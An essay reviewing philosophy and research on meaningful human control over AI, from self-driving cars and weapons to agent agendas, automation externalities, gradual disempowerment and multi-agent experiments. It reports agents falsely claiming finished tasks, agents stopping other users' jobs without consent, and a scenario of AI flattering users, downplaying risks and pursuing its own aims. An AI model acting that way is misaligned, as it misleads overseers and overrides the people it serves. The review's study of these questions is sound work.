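Even one person has many reasons for a single action. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) sort these reasons from proximal to distal for dual-mode cars, which can drive themselves or let a human drive. In their example, quoted by Veluwenkamp (2022), a car steers right. The driver's intention to steer right explains this, but so do her intention to leave the motorway, her plan to go home and get to bed early, and her general aim of doing well at work. The intention to steer is a proximal reason, simple and close in time to the action. Her plans and aims are more distal, and values and social norms can be distal reasons too.

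A car can respond well to proximal reasons but badly to distal ones. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) describe a car that slows, merges and yields to pedestrians when it should, but does not respond to the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. Someone who checked each manoeuvre separately might find nothing wrong.

Veluwenkamp argues that this literature has focused on the wrong things to track. Intentions and plans are states of mind, and at best they show a person's motivating reasons, the reasons the person acts on. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. An AI assistant would pack the umbrella if it tracked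 her motivating reasons, but not if it tracked her normative ones. This distinction is separate from the one between proximal and distal reasons, because a person can be wrong about either the next turning or a whole career.

Veluwenkamp thinks that meaningful human control must concern normative reasons, because the reasons-responsiveness theories of responsibility behind it do. Under these theories, responding to motivating reasons isn't enough for control. An addict responds to motivating reasons when she takes a drug because she wants a high and believes the drug will give her one, but she isn't in control, because she cannot act on the good reasons she has to stop.

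Veluwenkamp also identifies a new problem that this creates. Some reasons are "agent-relative", meaning that they apply to a particular person. I might have a reason to visit a woman because she is my mother. Other reasons are "agent-neutral". If my reason for visiting her is just that it would produce some happiness, anyone who could produce the same happiness has the same reason. Classical utilitarians think all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, a car that tracks the reasons for avoiding accidents tracks the designer's reasons, the owner's reasons and everyone else's equally. The tracking condition then cannot identify who controls the car or who is responsible when it causes harm, although several of its defenders use it for that purpose.

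Veluwenkamp sees three options for defenders of tracking. They could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, which would commit them to one side of a long dispute in ethics. They could go back to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of the theories of individual responsibility. Or they could stop using tracking to assign responsibility and rely on tracing alone, which is the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

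Veluwenkamp's reading is hard to reconcile with the case of the unlawful attack. The commander's normative reasons count against the attack, whatever the commander wants, so on this reading the weapon fails the tracking condition. But the commander picked a suitable tool and got the intended result, which looks like a clear example of human control. The commander can still be responsible through tracing, but the weapon would count as out of control merely because its user had a bad goal. The more permissive original version seems better for judging whether people have lost control, because on Veluwenkamp's reading any deliberate misuse of a system would count as a loss of control.

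### From conditions to design requirements

Engineers cannot do much with an instruction to track moral reasons, so Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) propose four properties that a design team can work on in *Meaningful human control*. One of their examples is hiring software that scores recorded video interviews on applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, and the software produces a list of applicants for the next round. Neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores.

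| Property | What it would involve for the hiring software |
|---|---|
| An explicit "moral operational design domain": stated limits on where the system can work and where it ought to | The limits reflect reasons such as reducing discrimination and letting applicants decide how to present themselves |
| Humans and AI have compatible representations of the task, the setting and each other's abilities | "Creativity" or "teamwork" means the same thing in the scores as it does to the employer and the applicants |
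| Humans have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The manager with the final say actually assesses candidates instead of signing off the list |
| Explicit links connect what the AI does to humans who know they are responsible | It is possible to find out who made the decisions behind a score, and those people knew what was at stake |

The third property supplies the power that the tracing condition leaves out. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from earlier work on human-machine systems, which amounts to:

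responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and have authority only over what they are able to control. A driver who may legally take the wheel, but whose car gives a warning only at the last second, has the authority to control the car but not the ability. The same is true of a manager who may overrule hiring software but does not know how it arrived at a score. Under this rule, neither should bear full responsibility for the result.

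The fourth property requires that anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system know at the time that they are responsible for it. It also requires that anyone who later investigates a bad result be able to find the decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this is stricter than the original tracing condition, and that it is harder to meet when many people contribute to a decision (the "problem of many hands") and when many technologies affect one another (the "problem of many things").

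Each property comes in degrees. In their view, a system that completely lacks any of the four is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. How much is enough depends on the setting, and they give no general threshold.

### Whether a human must approve each action

No autonomous system could satisfy the strictest readings of meaningful human control, which Wood (2026) calls a "ban in disguise". Wood is criticising the demand, made by Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, for human control over each individual attack. A weapon could not operate autonomously and still meet this demand. The demand would also rule out some long-established missile defences, which have to react faster than a person can. Human Rights Watch openly wants a ban, so "in disguise" does not fit its position. But Wood is right that a standard for using autonomous systems well should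 leave some way to use them.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a controller need not be close to the action in time or space. They doubted that the autonomous weapons of 2018 could meet their conditions for meaningful human control, but they based this doubt on what the weapons and their commanders could actually do. They accept that future weapons might meet the conditions with better technology, better institutions and suitable limits on use.

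Wood thinks even their tracking condition is too demanding. Suppose a smart thermostat cools an office because its owner is wearing a thick sweater, although a colleague who could get ill from the cold is about to visit. The thermostat does not respond to this moral reason, but Wood says the owner still controls it and simply forgot to change the setting. This is a good objection if the system must track all the normative reasons that apply to its owner. It is weaker against the original version of the condition, which allows a system to be under control while following its user's mistaken or even wicked reasons.

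Wood proposes exercising control in advance. For example, an anti-tank weapon might be able to tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from building sites and farms, or send it out only at night, when farmers are unlikely to be on their machines. They can also limit its range, set it to switch itself off after an hour and require matching readings from several sensors before it fires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make a similar point about cars. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control in a lane that cyclists can't enter.

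Having a human approve each action doesn't guarantee control. Military decision-support software recommends targets and leaves the choice to a person. If that person routinely defers to it, they have handed over their judgment even though they approve every strike. Wood calls this "will-offloading" and contrasts it with "will-extending", in which people use a machine they understand to carry out their own decision.

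But Wood uses "control" in a fairly narrow sense, in which people control their tools and actions but never fully control outcomes. Someone who fires blindly into the air, Wood says, controls the gun but not where the bullets land. This may be a sensible way to judge a soldier's use of a weapon, but it is less helpful when we want to know about the outcome, as we do with the hundred firms.

### An AI agent with one principal

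Setting limits in advance is especially important for AI agents, which plan and carry out long series of actions for a principal. Reviewing every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing the overall results may come too late to prevent harm. Baum and colleagues propose that the principal write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda states the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the values and commitments the agent should consider, and when it must consult a human. In effect, the principal writes down her distal reasons so that the agent can track them.

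The main example is a secretary agent that manages the correspondence of the head of a research group. It handles dozens of items an hour, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests. Each refusal is easy to defend, for example because the slot was taken or the topic was marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, and their requests conflict with earlier commitments to journalists and collaborators. Over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision. The head of the group cares a great deal about mentoring and would reject this pattern if she saw it.

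Suppose that 60 requests arrive in a week, 15 of them from students, and that the agent declines 20, including 12 from students. It has turned away 80 per cent of the students' requests and about 18 per cent of everyone else's. Examining any single refusal would not reveal this disparity. Although the agent tracked the proximal reasons in every case, it failed to track a distal one.

The same thing can happen with confidential work. The agent forwards an unpublished manuscript because a colleague asked for it and it was relevant to the conversation. After half a dozen such decisions, the manuscript has circulated far more widely than the principal's confidentiality rules allow.

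The principal probably never thought to write down that students should get priority. Baum and colleagues expect such omissions, so they describe agenda-setting as a cycle in which the principal writes an agenda, the agent works under it, and she then inspects the record for patterns and revises the agenda. She might add an instruction to consult her after the third refusal to a student in any week. This works only if the agenda expresses reasons and their exceptions, she can read the record, and her revisions change what the agent does. Baum and colleagues think that current agents probably don't meet these conditions. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished, and conclude that high-risk uses should wait. They also warn that agendas and inspection records could make a principal appear to have control that she lacks.

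They answer Veluwenkamp's worry about reasons that belong to no one in particular by arguing that the principal's roles make certain reasons hers. Everyone may have some reason to want students to do well, but she has a particular duty to these students because she supervises them. An agent that responds to that duty tracks her reasons. She must also answer for harms within the scope of her role, even when she was not at fault.

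This answer works only where there is a principal with a role, and Baum and colleagues restrict their account to such cases. The secretary agent's refusals resemble economy-wide delegation on a small scale, because many defensible decisions add up to something nobody chose. But they all come from one agent working for one person, who can look at the record and change the agenda. Baum and colleagues say their account would need further work to cover agents that negotiate with one another, several principals who share oversight, or a principal that is an institution. They think the technical arrangements could accommodate several principals and that the difficulty lies in analyzing responsibility. In the example of the hundred firms, every principal is an institution, and none has a role that covers what the other 99 do.

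## Whether an economy of delegated decisions tracks human reasons

Even if every AI system in an economy meets the tracking condition and responds to its principal's reasons, the economy as a whole may not respond to human reasons. In the example of the hundred firms it does not, although every system serves its principal perfectly and the economy consists only of people, their organisations and machines that follow their wishes.

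### Where the inference fails

Let *c* be the harm that each delegation does to every firm, which is 0.2 in the harsh version and 0.05 in the mild one. Delegating still gains a firm 10 units. If all 100 firms delegate, each ends up with 10 − 100*c*. When *c* is above 0.1, this is worse for every firm than if none had delegated. But a self-interested firm compares its gain of 10 only with *c*, the harm its own delegation does to it, so it refrains only when *c* is above 10.

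| *c* | Each firm's result if all delegate | Best choice for the firms together | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +5 | All delegate | All delegate |
| 0.2 | −10 | None delegate | All delegate |
| 5 | −490 | None delegate | All delegate |
| 11 | −1,090 | None delegate | None delegate |

As *c* rises from 0.1 to 10, the firms' reason against full delegation becomes a hundred times stronger, but they still delegate fully, so tracking fails. They stop when *c* is above 10, but this is only weak responsiveness, which Fischer and Ravizza came to think was not enough.

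In the mild version, the firms get a good outcome, but tracking fails there too, because they would have delegated just the same if *c* had been 0.2. The wolf classifier that detected only snow had the same fault. Anyone who judged this economy by its results would think it was working well until *c* rose.

One could object that the AI systems were not tracking human reasons in the first place, because harm to 99 other firms is a moral reason and none of them takes it into account. This is a good objection to the example so far on Veluwenkamp's reading, which requires systems to track the reasons that really apply. A firm that cared about the others as much as itself would compare 10 with 100*c* and correctly stop at 0.1.

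However, impartial firms can still reach a bad outcome in the threshold version, where every firm loses 20 once 60 of them delegate. If the other 99 firms are delegating, one refusal helps nobody, so even an impartial firm would delegate. All 100 can reason this way, each correctly given what the others are doing, and end up with −10 each. If only 59 had delegated, those firms would have gained 10 each and nobody would have lost anything. So an economy can fail to respond to a reason even when every firm in it gives that reason its full weight.

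### A model with workers who are also customers

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find a similar problem in a more realistic setting. In their model, workers who lose their jobs to AI spend less, which reduces the revenue of every firm in the industry. There are *N* identical firms, and each chooses what fraction of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI, but removes an amount ℓ of spending from the industry:

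ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*

Here *w* is the wage, λ is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product, and η is the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. All the firms sell at the same market price, so the loss of spending falls on them equally, and the firm that automates bears only ℓ/*N* of it. Each further task is also harder to automate, and *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises. As long as the answers lie between 0 and 1:

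- a firm's most profitable rate of automation is (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*;
- the rate that would maximise the firms' combined profits is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*.

Suppose AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and other income replaces 30% of what they lose. Then *s* is 0.7*w* and ℓ is 0.35*w*. If there are many firms, they automate about twice as much as would be best for their own profits. For example, if *k* equals *w*, they automate about 70% of tasks when 35% would be best for them.

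Automation in this model responds to the harm it causes, but too weakly. With *N* firms, when ℓ rises, the rate of automation they choose falls by only 1/*N* as much as it should. A monopolist responds fully, while a hundred competing firms respond at one per cent of the proper strength. Tracking is therefore a matter of degree, and competition weakens it. Better foresight would not help, because the firms in the model already know exactly what will happen. Competing firms automate too much because doing so is each firm's best choice whatever the others do.

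The size of the effect depends on facts about the labour market that cannot be derived from a model. If displaced workers quickly find jobs that pay as well, η is close to 1 and the problem mostly disappears. The basic version of the model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing on the industry's product. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and find that some excess automation remains.

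### A charge that restores tracking

An institution could restore tracking by charging each firm for the harm it does to the others. With 100 firms, the right charge for delegating is 99*c*. A firm then weighs its gain of 10 against the total harm, *c* + 99*c* = 100*c*.

| | *c* = 0.05 | *c* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the firm does to itself | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Charge | 4.95 | 19.8 |
| Firm's net gain from delegating | +5 | −10 |
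| What the firm does | Delegates | Refrains |

The outcome now changes when *c* crosses 0.1, which is the right point. This doesn't require the firms to become kinder or better informed.

Economists call this a Pigouvian tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas arrive at the same remedy, a tax on each automated task equal to ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), the share of the lost spending that the firm doesn't bear itself. With the numbers above and many firms, the tax would be about 35% of the wage. They find that taxing owners' income from capital would not work, because it reduces profits without changing which rate of automation is most profitable. A universal basic income would raise living standards, but it wouldn't change the incentive to automate either.

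Whoever sets the charge doesn't need to know what each firm gains by delegating, because each firm can compare its own gain, whether 6 or 15, with the charge. But they need to know *c* and how many firms it affects. For the tax on automation, the wage is easy to look up, but η depends on how people who lose their jobs will fare over several years.

A wrong estimate can make the charge useless. Suppose *c* is really 0.2 but the charge-setter thinks it is 0.08 and charges 7.92. Delegating still leaves a firm 10 − 0.2 − 7.92 = 1.88 better off, so all 100 delegate, suffer the harsh outcome and pay the charge too. Because the outcome depends on the charge-setter's estimate, it tracks the harm only if that estimate is good and kept up to date.

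The threshold version is harder still. The first 59 delegations do no harm, the 60th costs the firms 2,000 units between them, and the rest add nothing, so no single charge per delegation reflects the harm. Selling 59 permits would be simpler, but this requires knowing where the threshold is, and people may not find out until they have crossed it.

How the revenue from the charge is used also matters. In the mild version, each firm would end up with 0.05 instead of 5 if the charge-setter kept the revenue. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest spending it on retraining, which would raise η and so reduce both the harm and the tax needed to correct it.

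### Traffic as an intermediate case

City traffic lies between a single machine and an economy, because vehicles from many makers share the roads, under public rules, with people who own none of them. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) applies tracking and tracing to the roads, road users, vehicle designers and regulators as one system.

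They begin with three proposals for helping self-driving cars and people share the streets, which they take from the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, and they find drawbacks in each:

- Cars could imitate human drivers, even by speeding where most people speed. Car designers would then in effect be repealing speed limits that voters' representatives had approved.
- People could behave more like machines, with speed limiters for drivers and perhaps wearable devices that buzz to warn pedestrians. This would restrict people's freedom, including that of pedestrians who never chose to have self-driving cars around them.
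- Cars could hand control back to a human in difficult situations. But people are bad at taking over suddenly. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite a finding that it can take a driver anywhere from 2 to 26 seconds.

Mecacci and colleagues propose deciding in advance whose reasons the system should respond to in each situation. For a zebra crossing, they rank pedestrians and cyclists lowest, then people in vehicles, then vehicle designers, and finally the road authority, which represents the law and society's values. The system should respond to the lowest group whose wishes are compatible with those of all the groups above it. A pedestrian who crosses lawfully therefore gets priority, and a driver who refuses to stop loses control of the car. If a pedestrian stands in the road just to hold up traffic,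 priority passes to the people in the cars, who can honk or steer carefully around the pedestrian. But they can't run the pedestrian over, because the road authority's concern for safety always applies.

This illustrates how a public rule can make many separate machines respond to human reasons at once. Mecacci and colleagues concede that the machines would have to detect when one person's reasons conflict with another's. They hope well-designed streets could help with this.

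But the zebra rule deals with only one encounter at a time. Suppose, using the firms' numbers again, that 100 commuters each switch from the bus to a self-driving car because it saves them 10 minutes, and each extra car adds 0.2 minutes to everyone's journey, including journeys by bus. If all 100 switch, each of their commutes takes 10 minutes longer than before. This can happen even if every car stops at every zebra crossing. A city that wants its traffic to respond to congestion needs a different institution, such as a road charge.

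Mistakes in traffic can also be corrected over time. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes how designers, regulators and society can control vehicles from a distance by revising the vehicles' design and the rules. Aviation has done this well. Calvert, Johnsen and George report about one accident per million flights, and attribute this partly to gradual automation, systematic incident reporting and strong regulation. Unmanned aircraft developed outside the regular aviation industry, and their accident rate was about a hundred times that of piloted general aircraft, mainly because of badly designed controls.

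Economy-wide delegation provides fewer of these signals. A plane crash leads to an investigation, but a firm that stops training beginners has no accident to report. The resulting shortage of experienced workers may appear only years later, and no single firm's decision accounts for it.

### How far prices do the job

Prices already make large numbers of people respond to facts they don't know. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of tin. If tin becomes scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone, its price rises and tens of thousands of people use less of it without knowing why it is scarcer. Others switch to substitutes, which raises their prices too, and the adjustment spreads through the economy without anyone giving an order.

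This looks a lot like tracking. The users economise because other people now need the tin more urgently, and they would have gone on as before if that need had not arisen. So an aggregate outcome can respond to human reasons although nobody aims at it or even understands it. We can't conclude that an economy has stopped tracking human reasons just because nobody is in charge of it.

Hayek also doubted that a central authority could do the same job. Much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and is lost when officials turn it into statistics. This is a reasonable worry about the charge-setter, though a charge partly addresses it because the authority supplies only one number and firms still use their own knowledge of what they would gain. But that number is itself a statistic, and would not distinguish a firm that trains the industry's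 future experts from one whose beginners mostly leave the trade.

Prices also don't cover every harm. In the example, nobody owns the shared pool of experienced workers, so nobody charges the firms for shrinking it. A follower of Hayek might reply that experienced workers' wages will rise as they become scarce, making training profitable again. That is probably true to some extent, but training takes years, and a worker may then leave for a competitor that paid nothing towards it. In the model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, flexible wages delay over-automation but don't prevent it. The firms in that model have the knowledge Hayek cared about, because they can all foresee the fall in demand and the lower prices that come with it, but they still have no reason to consider the part of the loss that falls on others.

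Prices also give more weight to people with more money. Someone with $1,000 who would give a tenth of it for a medicine offers $100. Someone with $1 million who would give a thousandth of it for a watch offers $1,000, so producers will turn to watches first. This has always been true of markets, but employers have needed most people's work and have had to pay them for it. If AI did that work instead, prices might reflect people's wishes as accurately as ever, but mainly the wishes of those who own assets.

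### Gradual disempowerment as a loss of tracking

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this concern from markets to culture and the state. Their argument has six steps, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* sets out roughly as follows:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests reasonably well at present.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems need human labour and thought.
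3. Systems that rely on AI instead will serve human interests less well.
4. AI may also pursue the goals it receives more ruthlessly than people would, which makes any mismatch between those goals and human interests worse.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for example when powerful companies influence governments.
6. People could therefore lose their influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case humanity could die out.

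People influence a system explicitly by voting and buying, and implicitly by being needed. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that halved wages would cost it 40% of its revenue, so it has a strong reason to care what workers think. If most of the revenue came from taxes on AI companies and only 20% from taxes on wages, the same strike would cost it 10%. Similarly, a ruler who needs soldiers and officials has to worry about whether they will obey. If machines did those jobs, the government's behaviour would track what people want less closely, even if no law had changed.

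Kulveit and colleagues compare a country where AI does most of the work with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on taxing their citizens. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and its government still answers to its voters. A country might likewise keep a responsive government after AI has taken over most of the work, if its institutions were strong enough beforehand.

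In the account by 80,000 Hours, the process could begin when a financial firm's AI outperforms human traders and its competitors adopt AI too. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better business strategy. Officials find that they no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them. Media companies use AI to make content more addictive, which can change what people want. Throughout, the AI systems do what people tell them to. The board can still give a different order, but it needs a stronger and stronger reason to justify the cost, much as the firms needed *c* to pass 10 before they would stop.

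People could grow richer while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people lose influence compared with AI but may still live well, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also accepts that people could prosper without influence, but counts their disempowerment as permanent only if they have no realistic way to regain it. It points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. But many reasonable delegations could together weaken the institutions people would need to change those rules.

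If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the corrective charge is less reliable than it seemed, because a government that depended on AI companies for revenue might be reluctant to find that their products did much harm. The charge makes the economy track the interests of the people affected only as long as something makes whoever sets the charge track those interests too.

### Do people still direct AI that obeys them?

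The most detailed criticism comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes published online. It accepts that people may stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole would lose economic power. If AI systems don't own anything, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, they are easy to copy, so competition could push their wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax anything they earned above that cost. In culture, AI may produce most of what people watch and read, but people will still choose what to consume. In politics, the leaders of states and AI companies will keep their formal powers, and can ask truthful AI advisers whether they are about to lose them.

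On this view, power would probably become extremely concentrated among a few humans. The notes include a guess that everybody losing power while AI reliably serves its users is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe from AI with bad aims.

The economy would still track human reasons, but only those of owners and officials. This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose influence. But even if it is right, most of what Kulveit and colleagues predict for people with neither capital nor office would still happen.

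Ownership also guarantees less than the reply suggests. In the example, the hundred firms own everything and their AI systems obey them, yet every firm loses. The notes' answer is that only a few countries and companies would matter, and that they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. The layoff model gives this some support, because each of four firms bears a quarter of the harm it does, while each of a hundred bears a hundredth. So the argument is more convincing for a few great powers than for an economy of many thousands of competing businesses.

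The notes also describe how disempowerment might spread further. In this scenario, perhaps twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people come to prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down the risks. They decide it is fine for AI to spend some resources on its own aims. People who object use AI less and so lose ground to those who don't object. The systems stop serving their users faithfully, without anyone needing to plan a takeover.

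Some of this disagreement is about the word "aligned". If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer or user wants, a world full of aligned AI can still produce results that nobody wants. If an aligned AI must serve humanity's considered interests, gradual disempowerment through aligned AI is almost impossible by definition. The critics have a stronger case under the second definition, but that kind of alignment is also much harder to achieve.

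Another reply is that people will keep their political rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, considers the objection while defending its proposals for AI agents. It notes that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They could also tax the gains and direct the money towards people who lose their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that votes matter, but think they work partly because governments need their citizens for other things. We have little evidence about whether voting would still have much effect by itself, because no modern state has had voters whose labour it could do without.

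Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks this ignores most of the history of technology. People organise against changes they dislike, and may do so because of what they expect from AI rather than anything it has already done, just as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. This resistance could lead to a reversal or a major social conflict.

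Resistance is a kind of tracking, since people who object to an outcome are trying to make it respond to their reasons. Jedlička is right that a forecast should include resistance, but resistance helps only if it changes the outcome. All 100 firms could complain about the shortage of experienced workers and still keep delegating. Jedlička's argument gives more support to the claim that the future is hard to predict than to the claim that people will stay in control of it.

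### Whose reasons count

So far, the firms have all wanted the same thing, but people in a real economy disagree. Suppose that in the harsh version, where the firms lose 1,000 units between them, full delegation also makes goods cheaper and saves customers 1,500. Every firm would vote against this outcome, even though it leaves firms and customers together 500 units better off. We might then disagree about whether the economy should follow the firms' reasons or the customers'.

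The outcome tracks neither the firms' reasons nor the customers'. The firms would still have delegated if the customers had saved nothing, or if the firms' combined loss had been 2,000. Whether the outcome is good depends on whose reasons count, but tracking fails here for both groups.

In other cases, disagreement makes it unclear what tracking would even mean. Suppose that three equally large groups rank three policies on delegation:

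| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Allow it freely | Tax it | Ban it |
| Group B | Tax it | Ban it | Allow it freely |
| Group C | Ban it | Allow it freely | Tax it |

Group C might worry that a tax would make the government dependent on the revenue. Two of the three groups prefer free delegation to a tax, two prefer a tax to a ban, and two prefer a ban to free delegation. Whichever policy is chosen, a majority would prefer a different one. This is Condorcet's paradox, so there may be no such thing as the majority's reasons for an economy to track.

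People therefore need a procedure for settling which reasons prevail, such as the zebra rule at a crossing or legislation in a country, and we can ask whether the outcome responds to what that procedure settles. Mecacci and colleagues leave open which values should win, but, borrowing from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, they object to designers rewriting traffic law because designers' decisions may not "track the interests and ideas of ordinary people". The same objection applies to AI companies if their products in effect determine how many beginners an industry trains.

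### Good reasons that belong to no one

Now suppose that the AI systems limit delegation on their own. They advise every firm not to delegate any further when *c* is 0.2 and let delegation continue when it is 0.05, and the firms always accept. The outcome responds to the harm exactly as it should, even though nobody sets a charge and the owners have never heard of *c*.

It is less clear that humans control such an economy. Veluwenkamp's worry about reasons that apply to everyone equally is much more serious for an economy than for a single car. If the reason to avoid a harm belongs to no one in particular, the economy's response to it doesn't show that any human is in control. Baum and colleagues tie reasons to a principal's role, but nobody has a role that covers the whole economy.

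We can test for control by changing what people decide while keeping the facts the same. Suppose the firms in the mild version decide to keep training beginners, although it means giving up 5 units each. If the AI systems delegate anyway because the firms would be better off, the economy serves the firms' interests but does not respond to their decision. The firms are then in much the same position as a patient whose doctors give excellent treatment but ignore a refusal.

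Some people would not mind losing human control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that refusing to hand decisions to better-motivated AI could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of disempowerment might look like a utopia. These are serious arguments about whether human control is worth keeping, but they don't show that humans would still have it in an economy of delegated decisions.

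*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a better test. It defines effective human agency as people's practical ability, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. This test fits the original version of tracking, under which a commander can control a weapon while using it badly. If the firms could vote to keep training beginners and the AI systems would then comply, the firms would control the outcome in this respect, even though the vote left each firm 5 units poorer.

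## What studies of automated markets and groups of AI agents found

The hundred firms are hypothetical, but researchers can give real AI agents a shared resource and test whether serving each user well produces a good result for the group. They can also study markets where sellers already let software set prices. Most of this evidence concerns tracking. There is less evidence on tracing, and it comes mainly from experiments on how people behave when a machine acts for them.

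### One agent each, or one for everybody

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It compared giving each user in a group a separate AI agent with giving the whole group a single "coordinator". The users always shared something scarce. Researchers drew on one computing budget, programmers wanted their fixes in a software release before a deadline, patients needed urgent appointments at a full clinic, and groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip. The study covered 77 scenarios, usually with 20 runs per arrangement, and used up to five models.

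The table gives scores for two of Anthropic's Claude models as percentages of the best achievable result. The separate agents could communicate with each other.

| Setting | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

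In the food orders and bookings, one user asked for something specific, such as only a side dish. The coordinator honoured this request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The software release provides a fairly direct measure of tracking, because some fixes were worth more than others and there wasn't time for all of them. When the coordinator merged two fixes, the more valuable one went first 97–100% of the time. With separate agents this happened only 19–49% of the time, no better than a random order, even though each agent was doing its job of getting its own user's fix in.

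The coordinator may have done better because it read every request and so knew more. The clinic scenarios partly test this. When patients gave all the relevant facts in one call, separate agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol did almost as well as the coordinator (93% against 97%). When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents did much worse (57% against 93%). Missing information therefore explains much of the gap for GPT-5.6-sol, but less of it for Opus 5. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed a patient whose facts arrived over several calls, the agent handling the case had every fact by its last action and still didn't book the appointment.

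Agents also did less as groups grew. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A group can therefore get closer to the best total by overriding some of the people it serves, so a higher total does not necessarily mean more human control.

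Paliskara and colleagues could often correct these problems. Groups of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they had a lead agent instructed to rank jobs by value. In the software release, teams reached 97% when every agent knew the release manager's priorities and the lead dropped the least important fix. But a lead barely helped with the food orders and bookings, where agents kept checking out before reading their messages. Blocking the checkout until they had read them did help. Like the corrective charge on the hundred firms, these corrections depend on someone who knows the right priorities and can impose them on everyone.

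An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of grouping more cleanly. Groups of nine agents saw the same record, and each agent chose where to send a request. A group could complete up to eight jobs. Each agent's prompt also contained a number, either the same for the whole group or different for each member. Across all the groups, the two conditions used the same set of prompts and differed only in which agents were grouped together.

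With a model called Sol, groups whose agents saw the same number completed 5.12 jobs on average, and groups whose agents saw different numbers completed 7.25. Yet the agents chose option A almost equally often in both conditions, 160 times out of 216 with shared numbers and 158 with different ones. Presumably agents that saw the same number tended to choose the same option. An inspector who checked the agents one at a time could not have explained the difference, because nothing about the individual agents had changed.

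### Teams that share a goal

The users in those clinics and software releases wanted different things, so some conflict was inevitable. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, removed that conflict by giving a whole team one task. A manager agent split the work among eight coding agents, all running on the same Claude model. The researchers compared the team's output with that of one agent working alone, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

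In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

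With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and at most 5 for the two weakest. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So testing a model on its own is a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

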